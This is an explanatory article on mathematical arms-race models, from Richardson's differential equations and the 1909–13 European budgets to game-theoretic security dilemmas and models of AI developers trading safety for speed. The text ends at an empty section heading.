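# Formal arms-race models, from Richardson's equations to models of AI developers trading safety for speed

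## What an arms-race model is

An arms race is a lasting competition between hostile powers to acquire military strength, and an arms-race model describes one mathematically. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began describing the causes of war with equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Economists and political scientists later modeled arms races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Since 2013, researchers have used the same tools to study companies and states that compete to develop artificial intelligence (AI).

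Arms-race models are deliberately simple. The modeler writes down a few assumptions, as equations or a table of numbers, and works out what follows if they hold. This simplicity lets a reader trace a conclusion back to the assumption that produced it. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that "arms race" is a metaphor, that a model is also one because its equations resemble the world in some respects, and that people disagree about how literally to take the equations.

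Arms-race models differ in who the actors are, what they know, and what they can choose. The actors may be countries, alliances, single leaders or, in the AI models, development teams and firms. They may know a rival's strength exactly, know only their own, or know neither. They may choose whether to pursue a weapons programme, how much to spend, or how fast to do research, a speed they can change from day to day. Two modellers can use much the same mathematics and reach opposite conclusions because they made different assumptions about one of these.

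### Reaction rules and games

Before the First World War, the British government aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. If those navies had 20 and 15 battleships, Britain needed 35, and if one of them then built 5 more, Britain needed 40. This reaction rule sets the size of Britain's fleet by the size of its rivals' fleets, regardless of whether the extra ships are worth their price. An action-reaction model consists of such rules, one for each side, so each side's arming rises automatically with the other's. Richardson's equations are a model of this kind. Smith quotes his description of them as "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

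In a game, the players think before they act. The modeller assigns each player a numerical payoff for every possible outcome, and each player makes the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other is likely to do. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, introduced by the mathematician John Nash, in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. This makes the outcome stable, but not necessarily good for anyone. A game may have several equilibria.

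The two approaches overlap. Smith notes that in 1975 the economist Michael Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from the best strategies of two sides planning for nuclear war. The same equation can therefore describe a habit or a calculation, and a record of military budgets may fit both equally well. But the two lead to different behavior when circumstances change. If warships double in price, a government that calculates will reconsider how many to build, while one that follows a fixed rule will keep matching its rivals.

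### Two tables about arming

Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) describes a game simple enough to solve by inspection. Two governments simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost. If only one builds, it also gains an advantage and the other suffers a loss. Let the advantage be worth 2 and the loss 10, and suppose at first that weapons are cheap, with a cost of 1. In each cell, government A's payoff comes first.

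| Cost of arming: 1 | B arms | B does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | −1, −1 | 1, −10 |
| A does not arm | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B arms, A gets −1 by arming and −10 by holding back. If B does not arm, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. Arming is better for A either way, and the same goes for B. So both arm and end up with −1 each, although each would have gotten 0 if neither had armed. Economists call this game the Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by informing on the other, and so both go to jail for longer than if both had stayed silent.

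Now raise the cost of arming to 4 and leave everything else as it was.

| Cost of arming: 4 | B arms | B does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | −4, −4 | −2, −10 |
| A does not arm | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B arms, A should still arm, since −4 is better than −10. But if B holds back, A now does best to hold back too, because arming alone yields −2. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both arm and one in which neither does, and both governments prefer the second. This game is called a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's description of hunters who can catch a stag if all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. A hunter who trusts the others to stay does best to stay too.

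A believable assurance can move both governments from arming to restraint in the stag hunt, where each one's best choice depends on what the other will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Baliga and Sjöström stress, an assurance changes nothing, because a government that believes it still does better by arming.

Scholars have long used both games to argue that much international conflict comes from the absence of any authority above governments rather than from aggressive intentions. Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, objects that the two games are usually inadequate models of that problem. In both games, each government chooses once between two options without seeing the other's choice, whereas real governments arm by degrees over years and watch each other throughout.

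### Private information and types

The tables also assume that each government knows the other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström instead assume that each government's cost of arming is known only to itself. They argue that even when a weapon's price is public, its real cost to a leader depends on how much the leader cares about other uses for the money, such as relieving poverty, and on whether new weapons bring prestige at home. Game theorists call this kind of private characteristic a player's type.

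Suppose A's cost is 4, and A knows that B's cost is either 1 or 4 but not which. As the first table showed, a rival with cost 1 arms whatever the other side does. Let p be the probability A assigns to B arming. If A arms, its payoff is −4 with probability p and −2 otherwise, an average of −2 − 2p. If A holds back, its average payoff is −10p. The two averages are equal when p is one quarter, and above that arming is better. So if A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B's cost is 1, A arms, even though it would most like neither side to arm. If that chance is only 10 percent, A can hold back, provided it expects a rival with cost 4 to hold back too.

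In *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), a later paper on the same game, Baliga and Sjöström attach a motive to each number. The loss from being caught unarmed stands for fear, and the advantage from arming alone for greed. In the example, A arms purely out of fear. If B also cannot be sure of A's type, A's fear gives B a reason to arm. This is the core of the security dilemma, in which arming for defence makes a rival less secure, so the rival arms too.

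### Turning effort into a chance of winning

In the two tables, a government that arms alone is certain to gain an advantage. Often, though, more effort only improves the odds of winning. A contest success function is a formula that turns the rivals' efforts or performance into each one's chance of winning. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, lists wars, patent races, lawsuits, political campaigns and sports among the contests that economists analyse with such a function.

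Take two sides that spend 60 and 40 units of effort. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two ways of converting those numbers into odds. One way is to look at the ratio. In the simplest version the bigger spender's chance is its share of the total, 60/(60 + 40), or 60 percent. The other way, the logistic form, depends only on the lead, here 20 units:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

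Here exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how reliably the better performer wins. A lead of 20 gives a 69 percent chance of winning when m is 0.04 and a 98 percent chance when m is 0.2. When m is 0, each side has an even chance regardless of effort. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

The choice between the two formulas can determine whether peace is possible in the model. If the efforts fall to 20 and 0, the ratio formula gives the spender a certain victory, while the logistic formula still gives it a 69 percent chance, because the lead is still 20. Hirshleifer concluded that two sides that spend nothing can be in equilibrium under the logistic formula but never under the ratio formula, where the smallest outlay by either raises its chance from 50 to 100 percent. With m at 0.04 and a prize worth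 100, the first unit of effort under the logistic formula raises the spender's chance by about one percentage point. That gain is worth about 1, the same as the unit costs, so neither side gains by starting.

### Build-ups without an end, and races with a prize

Smith, following the historian Joseph Maiolo, observes that arms races, unlike foot races, have no start or finish line. Two navies can keep adding ships for as long as their governments can fund them, and a country that falls behind one year can build more the next. But a contest to invent the atomic bomb or a very powerful AI system has a finish line, and the side that crosses it first may win something that the loser cannot get back by spending more later.

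Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, argue that the two kinds of rivalry also carry different risks. When states pile up existing weapons, the main risks are war and wasted money. When they race for a new technology, the work itself can go wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the virus behind the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 probably came from a research laboratory. They add that states have far more control over this kind of risk than over the outbreak of war, because they can choose to work more slowly and carefully.

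The AI models start from that choice and assume a safety-speed trade-off, in which more precaution means slower progress. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) subtract a team's safety level from its capability to get its score in the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where people played the part of developers, a safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives a physical reason for the trade-off, that chips busy with safety research cannot train a stronger model at the same time. The trade-off is still an assumption, because a precaution that also made an AI system work better might not slow progress at all.

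Most of these modellers also assume a shared disaster, an accident that harms every player, whoever causes it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. But in *To regulate or not* (2019), a careless developer risks only a setback of its own. In models that run through time, the danger is expressed as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a chance of about 11 percent over a year.

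This example uses invented numbers to show how the trade-off and the shared disaster interact. Two equally capable developers each choose a safety level of 0.9 or 0.8, the chance that their technology causes no disaster if they win. If they choose the same level, each wins half the time. A developer that chooses 0.8 while its rival chooses 0.9 wins 60 percent of the time. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The table gives one developer's average payoff when it values a rival's safe win at 0 and at 0.4.

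| Choices | Rival's safe win worth 0 | Rival's safe win worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.630 |
| It cuts, the rival does not | 0.480 | 0.624 |
| The rival cuts, it does not | 0.360 | 0.552 |
| Both cut to 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.560 |

When a rival's safe win is worth nothing to a developer, the developer does better by cutting safety, whether the rival is careful (0.480 against 0.450) or also cuts (0.400 against 0.360). As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cut and end up worse off than if both had stayed careful, and the chance of disaster doubles from 10 to 20 percent. When a rival's safe win is worth 0.4, a developer does best to match whatever its rival does, which makes the race a stag hunt. The two columns have the same capabilities, odds and dangers, and differ only in how much a developer minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

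This line of models starts with Richardson's equations for the years before 1914, followed by games about mistrust, such as Baliga and Sjöström's, and models of races to invent a new weapon. Armstrong and colleagues applied the approach to AI developers in 2013. Later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues and by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (*Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022) studied luck, secrecy and unequal rivals. Other researchers ran AI races over many rounds with simulated developers, people and language models as players. In 2026, work by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan examined when rivals would choose to slow down.

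## Richardson's equations and the arms race before 1914

Richardson was a meteorologist before he studied war. When the First World War began, he was superintendent of an observatory in Scotland, and he later left to drive an ambulance in France as a conscientious objector. According to Nautilus' *Cloudy with a Chance of War*, a friend from those years remembered him saying "let x be the will to hate". Rapoport's encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry* traces this mathematical approach to his work in meteorology. Weather obeys laws, though it looks random to anyone who does not know how air masses move, and Richardson suspected the same of war. So he wrote equations for how the arms of two hostile nations change over time, leaving out ultimatums, dynastic claims and diplomacy.

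### Reaction, fatigue and grievance

Let x be the arms of country A and y the arms of country B, measured for instance by annual military spending. Richardson's equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which A's arms are growing. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms. If k is 0.5 a year and B spends £10 million, this term raises A's spending by £5 million a year. The term −ax is fatigue, which represents how cost and weariness slow further arming. The constant g is A's grievance, which is positive if A resents its situation and negative if A is content. The second equation has the same three parts for B. The coefficients k, l, a and b are always positive.

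Suppose both countries scrap all their weapons, so that x and y are 0. The reaction and fatigue terms vanish, but A's arms still grow at the rate g and B's at the rate h. Richardson concluded that disarmament lasts only if both sides are also satisfied. If B alone disarms, A's remaining arms give B a reason to start again.

At an equilibrium neither side's arms are changing, so ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Taking y from the second of these and putting it into the first gives A's equilibrium level, and the same steps give B's:

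x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

Suppose that A's arms rise 1 unit above this level. The level at which B would come to rest then rises by l/b, which in turn raises A's resting level by k/a times l/b, or kl/(ab). If ab exceeds kl, this number is below 1, so each round of reactions is smaller than the one before and both sides return to a stable equilibrium. If kl exceeds ab, each round is larger and spending grows without limit.

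The exact calculation agrees. Small departures from equilibrium grow or shrink at two rates, the solutions for λ of

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

Both solutions are real. Their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. When the product is positive, both solutions are negative, so departures from equilibrium die out. When it is negative, one solution is positive, and a departure grows exponentially. Grievances do not appear in this condition, so they affect where the equilibrium lies but not whether spending returns to it.

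The table shows two identical countries in four invented cases. Fatigue outweighs reaction in the first case (k = l = 1, a = b = 2), and reaction outweighs fatigue in the other three (k = l = 2, a = b = 1). The grievances g and h are both 10 in the first two cases and −10 in the last two.

| Each side's arms | Strong fatigue, both aggrieved | Strong reaction, both aggrieved | Strong reaction, both content, starting at 11 | Strong reaction, both content, starting at 9 |
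|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| After 1 year | 6.3 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| After 2 years | 8.6 | 63.9 | 17.4 | 2.6 |
| After 3 years | 9.5 | 190.9 | 30.1 | −10.1 |

With strong fatigue, the two aggrieved countries settle at 10 each, but with strong reaction, the same grievances produce a runaway race. In the last two columns, the countries are contented and have no quarrel with each other, but the equilibrium at 10 is unstable. If they start slightly above it, they arm without limit because each is frightened by the other's weapons. Richardson thought that people often mistook defensiveness of this kind (a large k or l) for aggressive intentions (a large g or h).

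A runaway arms race is easier to start when more countries are involved. Rapoport's entry describes Richardson's finding that three nations can be stable in every pair but unstable together. For example, suppose three identical countries each have a reaction coefficient of 1 and a fatigue coefficient of 1.5. Any two of them are stable, since 1.5 × 1.5 exceeds 1 × 1. But when all three arm, each reacts to two rivals, so their combined reaction coefficient of 2 exceeds the fatigue coefficient of 1.5 and the system is unstable.

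### The budgets of 1909 to 1913

The last column of the table ends with negative arms, which make no literal sense. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, a letter to *Nature*, Richardson (1938) dealt with this by redefining x as "threats minus co-operation", counting trade, travel and correspondence as co-operation. To measure x in money, he subtracted an alliance's exports to the other side from its defence budget. A negative x then means that trade outweighs threats.

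The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce the test he built on this definition. One side was France and Russia, with a combined defence budget U, and the other was Germany and Austria-Hungary, with a combined budget V. Because the alliances were similar in size, Richardson assumed that they were alike in temperament too, with the same reaction coefficient (k = l) and the same fatigue coefficient (a = b). Adding the two equations then gives one equation for the total:

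d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

He also assumed that exports between the alliances stayed constant. If all this holds, a graph of the yearly rise in U + V against U + V itself should be a straight line with slope k − a. These are the budgets, in millions of pounds:

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 |
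| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 |

Five totals give four yearly rises. Richardson paired each rise with the average of the totals before and after it. The last column shows the rise that the best-fitting straight line gives at that average.

| Years | Average total | Actual rise | Rise on the line |
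|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 1910–11 | 209.85 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| 1912–13 | 263.85 | 50.3 | 50.4 |

The line has a slope of about 0.73 a year and reaches zero at a total of about £195 million. A positive slope means that k exceeds a, so kl exceeds ab and the equilibrium is unstable. The same pattern appears in the totals, which exceed £195 million by 4.2, 9.8, 19.9, 43.7 and 94.0 million, each amount a little more than double the one before.

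Richardson found the fit hard to believe. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* quotes him placing the foreign politics of the time somewhere "between the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man". He put the crossing at £194 million and interpreted it as the defence spending that good will between the alliances would have offset. Actual spending in 1909 was £199 million. On this reading, Europe's defence budgets were about 2 percent too high for peace, and slightly fewer arms or slightly more trade would have set off a spiral of disarmament instead.

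The crossing point is weak support for this. It lies below every total in the data, and its position depends on both trade and grievances, whose effects cannot be separated on the graph. The crossing would be in the same place if exports were £195 million and there were no grievances on balance, or if exports were £245 million and grievances added £36.5 million a year to spending.

### Fear or rivalry

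Richardson's equations have each side react to the size of the other's arms, which he associated with fear. He also considered rivalry, in which each side reacts to the gap between the other's arms and its own:

dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g

dy/dt = L(x − y) − by + h

Collecting the terms in x puts the first equation in the old form, with K as the reaction coefficient and a + K as the fatigue coefficient. The stability condition becomes (a + K)(b + L) > KL. The left side expands to KL plus three positive terms, so the condition always holds and a runaway is impossible. With K = L = 2, a = b = 1 and grievances of 10, two equal rivals settle at 10 each. When each side reacted to the rival's whole stock instead, the same coefficients produced the runaway in the second column of the first table.

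Richardson judged the rivalry equations inadequate because arms races do occur, though he had no doubt that rivalry played some part. His argument depends on the premise that real arms races are runaways. A fresh grievance would also raise spending in the rivalry model, but by less each year as spending approached a new, higher resting level, whereas the increases before 1914 grew every year.

In another variant, each side reacts to how fast the other's arms are growing. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2016), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, found that arms then return to their normal level as long as both sides respond to an increase with a smaller one, no matter how weak fatigue is. So whether a race escalates without limit in the model depends heavily on which feature of the rival's arsenal a government watches, and governments do not announce which feature they watch.

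### How much the fit proves

A line can always be drawn through two points, so only two of Richardson's four could have missed his. Rapoport was unimpressed by the fit because the theory has many adjustable constants and there are few data points. Rattinger (1976) argued more generally, in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, that close fits are to be expected when a series is short. With six observations and four explanatory variables, a statistical model must account for more than 99 percent of the variation before the result is significant at the usual level. But Richardson's line has just two adjustable numbers and comes within £1 million of every point, so luck is a poor explanation for the fit. The harder problem is that quite different theories predict the same line.

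Suppose that neither alliance pays any attention to the other, but arms manufacturers and admirals push up each one's budget, so that spending above some base level grows by 73 percent a year. The yearly rise in the combined budget, plotted against its size, is again a straight line with a slope of 0.73. This explanation fits Richardson's graph as well as his own does. Economists call the difficulty of telling such explanations apart an identification problem. Smith adds a third possibility, that both sides are responding to some other country. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas rejected the action-reaction account altogether, arguing from the histories of individual weapons that states arm mainly for domestic reasons.

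Richardson's totals lie on a smooth curve, but adding the two alliances' budgets together removed useful information and hid a failure of his simplified equations. Those equations assume that both sides have the same coefficients and constant exports, in which case the gap between their budgets should move toward a fixed value, more slowly each year. Instead, the gap widened by more each year. France and Russia outspent Germany and Austria-Hungary by £31.4 million in 1909, and by £34.0 million, £40.7 million and £51.3 million in the next three years. In 1913 Germany, whose budget had barely moved between 1909 and 1911, added £27.2 million, and the gap fell to £44.4 million.

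### Later arms races

Cold War researchers had longer series of budgets and better statistics, but they also had more decisions to make. They could measure arms by spending, by spending as a share of national income or by number of warheads, and they had to choose an exchange rate, a time lag and a period over which to treat the coefficients as constant. Smith points out that when an estimate disagrees with the equations, nobody can tell whether the equations or one of these choices is wrong. A researcher can also keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed.

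The coefficient *a* can be interpreted in more than one way. Richardson took it to represent fatigue, but the same term appears if a government closes part of the gap to its target level of arms each year, or if its bureaucracy is slow to change anything. A statistical estimate of *a* cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Few studies have confirmed Richardson's equations, even with all that freedom. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly describe as arms racing, and found that in most of them the two sides' spending was independent. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000) noted that regressions had found little evidence of a Richardson race even between Greece and Turkey. They instead used a repeated game in which each country chooses a high or a low share of military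 spending. Beckmann and colleagues applied the equations to the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, using a database of events from news reports, and found that one of the model's important predictions failed.

Richardson's model looked more promising for India and Pakistan. Smith and the economist Paul Dunne found evidence of a stable action-reaction process in the two countries' military spending from 1962 to 1997. It seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries openly became nuclear powers. Nuclear arsenals may have changed what a rival's conventional spending meant, or the earlier relationship may have been partly a product of the measures chosen. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that studies of the two countries' budgets disagreed on whether they were in an arms race.

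These results undermine the idea that fixed coefficients estimated from past budgets will predict the next decade's. They do not show that governments ignore their rivals, because spending is a poor measure of military strength. One country may get far more for its money than another, and a government may answer new missiles with a change of plan that costs little.

### From arms races to war

Richardson set out to explain war, but his equations do not model the decision to fight. In the unstable case, spending grows without limit. Richardson took this to mean war, though a critic remarked that bankruptcy seemed the more natural interpretation.

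The historical record he assembled was ambiguous. Historians mentioned arms races in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) counted just three great arms races, which he considered too few for statistics. Two had ended in the world wars. The third, between the American and Soviet blocs, was under way when he wrote and ended four decades later without a war between the superpowers.

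In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported a strong connection between arms races and war, and critics attacked his choice of cases and his methods. Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, finds no clear consensus since then, though researchers have improved the tests by including rivals that did not race. It is hard to tell whether arms races cause wars, because countries that expect a war buy weapons. An arms race may come before a war because it caused the war, or because both grew out of the same hostility.

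Intriligator and the economist Dagobert Brito argued that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament races lead to war, because a side with too few weapons to retaliate invites attack. *Arms Races and War Initiation* objects that their result depends on questionable assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack and what a nuclear war would be like.

Smith defends Richardson but concedes much of this. Economists use supply and demand curves to organise their questions about markets without expecting any real market to follow a particular pair of lines. Smith thinks the arms race equations serve the same purpose, helping researchers ask who is reacting to whom, how quickly, and what holds spending back. But hardly any evidence could refute equations used this flexibly. Richardson was modest about them. In 1951 he wrote that treating large groups as deterministic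 was instructive provided one remembered that it was "a caricature". He also remarked that people would behave this way "if they did not stop to think", which implies that they could behave differently.

### Missile planners who do think

A government that does stop to think may still behave as Richardson's equations describe. In *Some simple models of arms races*, Intriligator (1964) redrew the Richardson model as a pair of reaction curves, which give each side's best stock of weapons for any stock the rival might hold. In a 1975 article, he used the aims of military planners preparing for a missile war to explain why a particular stock would be best.

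Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, summarise the war model. Each side begins with a stock of missiles and chooses how fast to fire and how much of its fire to aim at enemy missiles rather than cities. A missile destroys f enemy missiles when aimed at them, or causes v casualties when aimed at a city. Planners choose the strategy with the best outcome, judged by the missiles left and the casualties suffered on both sides when the war ends. The best strategy is to fire at the maximum rate, first at missiles and then at cities, and then to stop. How well a side does depends on the initial stocks, and political leaders can use this to judge what an extra missile is worth.

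A stripped-down example with invented numbers shows how Richardson's form emerges. Country A wants to deter B by being able to cause 10 million casualties even after B has fired everything at A's missiles. If v is 100,000, A needs 100 missiles to survive the attack. If f is 0.5, B's attack destroys half as many missiles as B fires. So A needs 100 missiles plus half of B's stock. Let A close a fraction a of the distance to that target each year, and write x and y for the two stocks:

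dx/dt = a(0.5y + 100 − x)

This is Richardson's first equation, with k equal to 0.5a and g equal to 100a. But the "grievance" term now represents the number of missiles needed for retaliation, and the "fatigue" term represents only the speed at which A adjusts.

If B reasons in the same way, both settle at 200 missiles. With f at 0.9, they settle at 1,000. If f is above 1, because missiles have become very accurate or carry several warheads each, no stock is large enough and both sides build without limit. In this example, whether Richardson's condition for a runaway (kl exceeds ab) is met depends on weapons technology, not national temperament.

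These planners calculate, but they take the rival's present stock of arms as given. Brito and Intriligator point out that this short-sighted behaviour makes the equilibrium stable in Brito's earlier model, in which countries divide their income between weapons and consumption. If each country instead predicts the rival's future arms from its current arms and their rate of growth, the equilibrium may not be stable. The planners also never consider whether the rival wants to attack, which the governments in Baliga and Sjöström's game must guess.

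## Arming out of fear: the security dilemma as a game

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) put the rival's intentions at the centre of the decision to arm. A householder can bar the windows and avoid dark streets without alarming the neighbours, but states have few precautions of this kind. They face a security dilemma because the forces that protect them can also threaten others. A British navy strong enough to keep the shipping lanes open was also strong enough to raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies.

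Jervis was puzzled that states may arm even when all of them would rather not. In the stag hunt, every hunter's first choice is for everyone to stay and catch the stag, so nobody has an obvious reason to leave. But a hunter may worry that another has misunderstood the situation, cannot resist a passing rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the group. Voicing this worry makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to doubt the speaker. States also worry that today's leaders cannot bind their successors, so a government may trust its neighbour and still arm against whoever comes to power there next.

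Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when a mistake could be disastrous for a state. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch events on the Continent calmly, because it would have time to respond once an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria, with strong powers on its borders, might be in grave danger by then. So Austria threatened its neighbours by trying to control their politics, which Britain had no need to do. Military technology also matters, because a state can wait to see what others intend when defending is easier than attacking.

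Leaders who do not understand the dilemma make it worse. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation claiming to be the target of the NATO treaty should remember the Biblical saying about the guilty who flee when no one pursues. On that reasoning, a rival's fear is proof of its bad intentions. Jervis also described the opposite mistake, made by British leaders in the 1930s, who treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War.

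### What a build-up reveals

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that suspicion can grow even between leaders who make no errors of reasoning, so correcting misunderstandings may not be enough to escape the dilemma. Some states in Kydd's game are greedy and want to expand, while others are security seekers that only want to keep what they have. Each state knows its own type and has some unreliable intelligence about the other's. Depending on this intelligence, a security seeker may be trusting or fearful, and its rival does not know which. States can build weapons in the first of two rounds and can still attack in the second. Striking first brings an advantage, without which two security seekers would have no reason to fight.

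In an example with invented numbers, state A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that state B is greedy. Greedy states always build, and so do the half of security seekers that are fearful. In 100 such cases, B would be greedy in 20 and fearful in 40, so it would build in 60. If A sees B build, the chance that B is greedy rises to 20 in 60, or one third. A is right to become more suspicious, even though B is probably afraid rather than greedy. If B does not build, A can conclude that B is a security seeker.

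Restraint is convincing here because a greedy state would not copy it. Kydd points out that a concession with no military value does not reassure, since an aggressor would make it too, while one that leaves a state open to conquest is too dangerous. A reassuring gesture must therefore carry a moderate risk. Kaiser Wilhelm II once told a British newspaper that Germany was building its fleet for use against Japan, a claim he could make without risk, and relations with Britain got worse. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which arms races and wars are especially damaging, are the most likely to use restraint as a signal.

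Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, give a formula for how much suspicion peace can survive. A "bad" state always arms. A normal state gets 1 if neither side arms, 0 if both do, g if it arms alone and −l if only the rival arms. Let q be the chance that the rival is bad, and suppose that a normal rival holds back. Then holding back yields (1 − q) − ql on average and arming yields (1 − q)g. Holding back is at least as good as long as

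q ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

The earlier stag hunt, in which arming cost 4, corresponds to g = 0.5 and l = 1.5. The limit is then 25 percent, as before. But each side's estimate of the chance that the other is bad has to be below this limit. Suppose B is certain that A is normal, while A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is bad. A arms, and B, which can work this out, has to arm as well, even though it trusts A.

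Taking turns can make peace easier. Suppose A moves first and B copies what it sees. In the payoffs of the earlier table, A gets −4 by arming, because B follows, and −10 by holding back if B arms anyway. A therefore holds back as long as the chance of B arming anyway is below 40 percent, up from 25 percent without turns. If B misreads restraint as arming 10 percent of the time, the limit falls to 33 percent. If B misreads it 20 percent of the time, the limit is 25 percent again, and taking turns no longer helps.

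Acemoglu and Wolitzky then let the two sides repeat this game, taking turns to go first. When everyone knows about a misreading, two normal states eventually settle into peace. But when only the observing side knows what it saw, a single error can ruin the relationship. B mistakes A's restraint for hostility and arms. A sees B arming, does not know why, and arms in turn, which seems to confirm B's first impression. If both sides remember everything, they can stay in conflict forever. If each remembers only the latest move, they eventually try peace again, because a long conflict is little evidence of who is to blame. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this pattern to Colombia's repeated civil wars between Liberals and Conservatives from the 1850s to the 1950s.

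Kydd concluded in later work that conflicts between two security seekers are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. In the version with short memories, better information does not have that effect. When misreadings are rarer, fewer conflicts start, but each apparent act of hostility is stronger evidence of bad intentions, so the conflicts last longer. This result depends on the extreme assumption that players care only about the current round, so none will take a risk to find out whether the rival would respond well.

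Some evidence suggests that mistrust itself can produce hostility. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a study of Croatian villages that happened to receive Serbian radio, including nationalist programmes meant for Serbs. These villages voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties, though voting for such a party is very different from starting an arms race.

### How a little fear spreads

In Kydd's model, states are either greedy or security-seeking. If greedy states are rare enough, a security seeker has no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström showed that this may not hold when states differ by degrees. In their game, a government's cost of arming is known only to itself and can fall anywhere in a range.

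Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Arming alone brings an advantage worth 1, and being the only one without new weapons brings a loss of 121. A government that expects its rival to arm with probability p gains 121p on average by avoiding the loss, and (1 − p) from the possible advantage. It arms if its cost is below the sum, 1 + 120p. Let G(p) be the share of governments that would arm at a given p:

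G(p) = 0.01 + 1.2p, up to a maximum of 1

If governments were sure that their rivals would hold back, p would be 0 and only the 1 percent with costs below 1 would arm. These governments arm whatever the other side does. But everyone knows that they exist, so p is at least 0.01. When p is 0.01, governments with costs below 2.2 arm, which raises the share that arms to 2.2 percent. Since everyone can work this out, p is at least 0.022, and the share rises again.

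| Step of reasoning | Share that arms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 72% |
| 16 | 87% |
| 17 | 100% |

These are steps in the two governments' reasoning before either has built anything, not years. Both end up certain to arm, although in about 98 cases out of 100 neither is the type that always arms, and both would have preferred that nobody did. Making hostile governments rarer does not prevent this. If only one government in a million always armed and the slope stayed at 1.2, the share would still reach 100 percent after 67 steps.

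The number of nearly hostile governments matters more. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the fear spreads to everyone, however small the advantage from arming, if the share of governments with costs below any amount c is at least c divided by the loss. Evenly spread costs meet this condition. The fear spreads much less if low costs are unusual. When the share with costs below c is (c/100)², and the advantage is raised to 10 so that 1 percent of governments still always arm, the share that arms goes from 1 percent to 1.2 and stops at about 1.3, because few governments have costs close enough to those of the hostile ones for the fear to reach them. An arms race is then no longer inevitable, but it remains possible, because a government that is sure its rival will arm still does best to arm.

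The spiral also requires distrust on both sides, so openness by one side alone can be enough to stop it. Suppose costs are evenly spread, as before, but everyone knows that B's cost is 50. B would arm only if it thought A was quite likely to, and A knows that. So there is an equilibrium in which B holds back, and A does too unless it is among the 1 percent that always arm. The same is true for any publicly known cost above 2.2.

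The argument requires the governments to agree on how costs are distributed, know that they agree, and follow the reasoning for 17 steps. If they stopped after three steps, fewer than 4 percent would arm. It is hard to believe that any cabinet has reasoned through all 17. The example is more convincing as an explanation of why a small fear is hard to contain than as a forecast that everyone will arm.

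### Why talk can help

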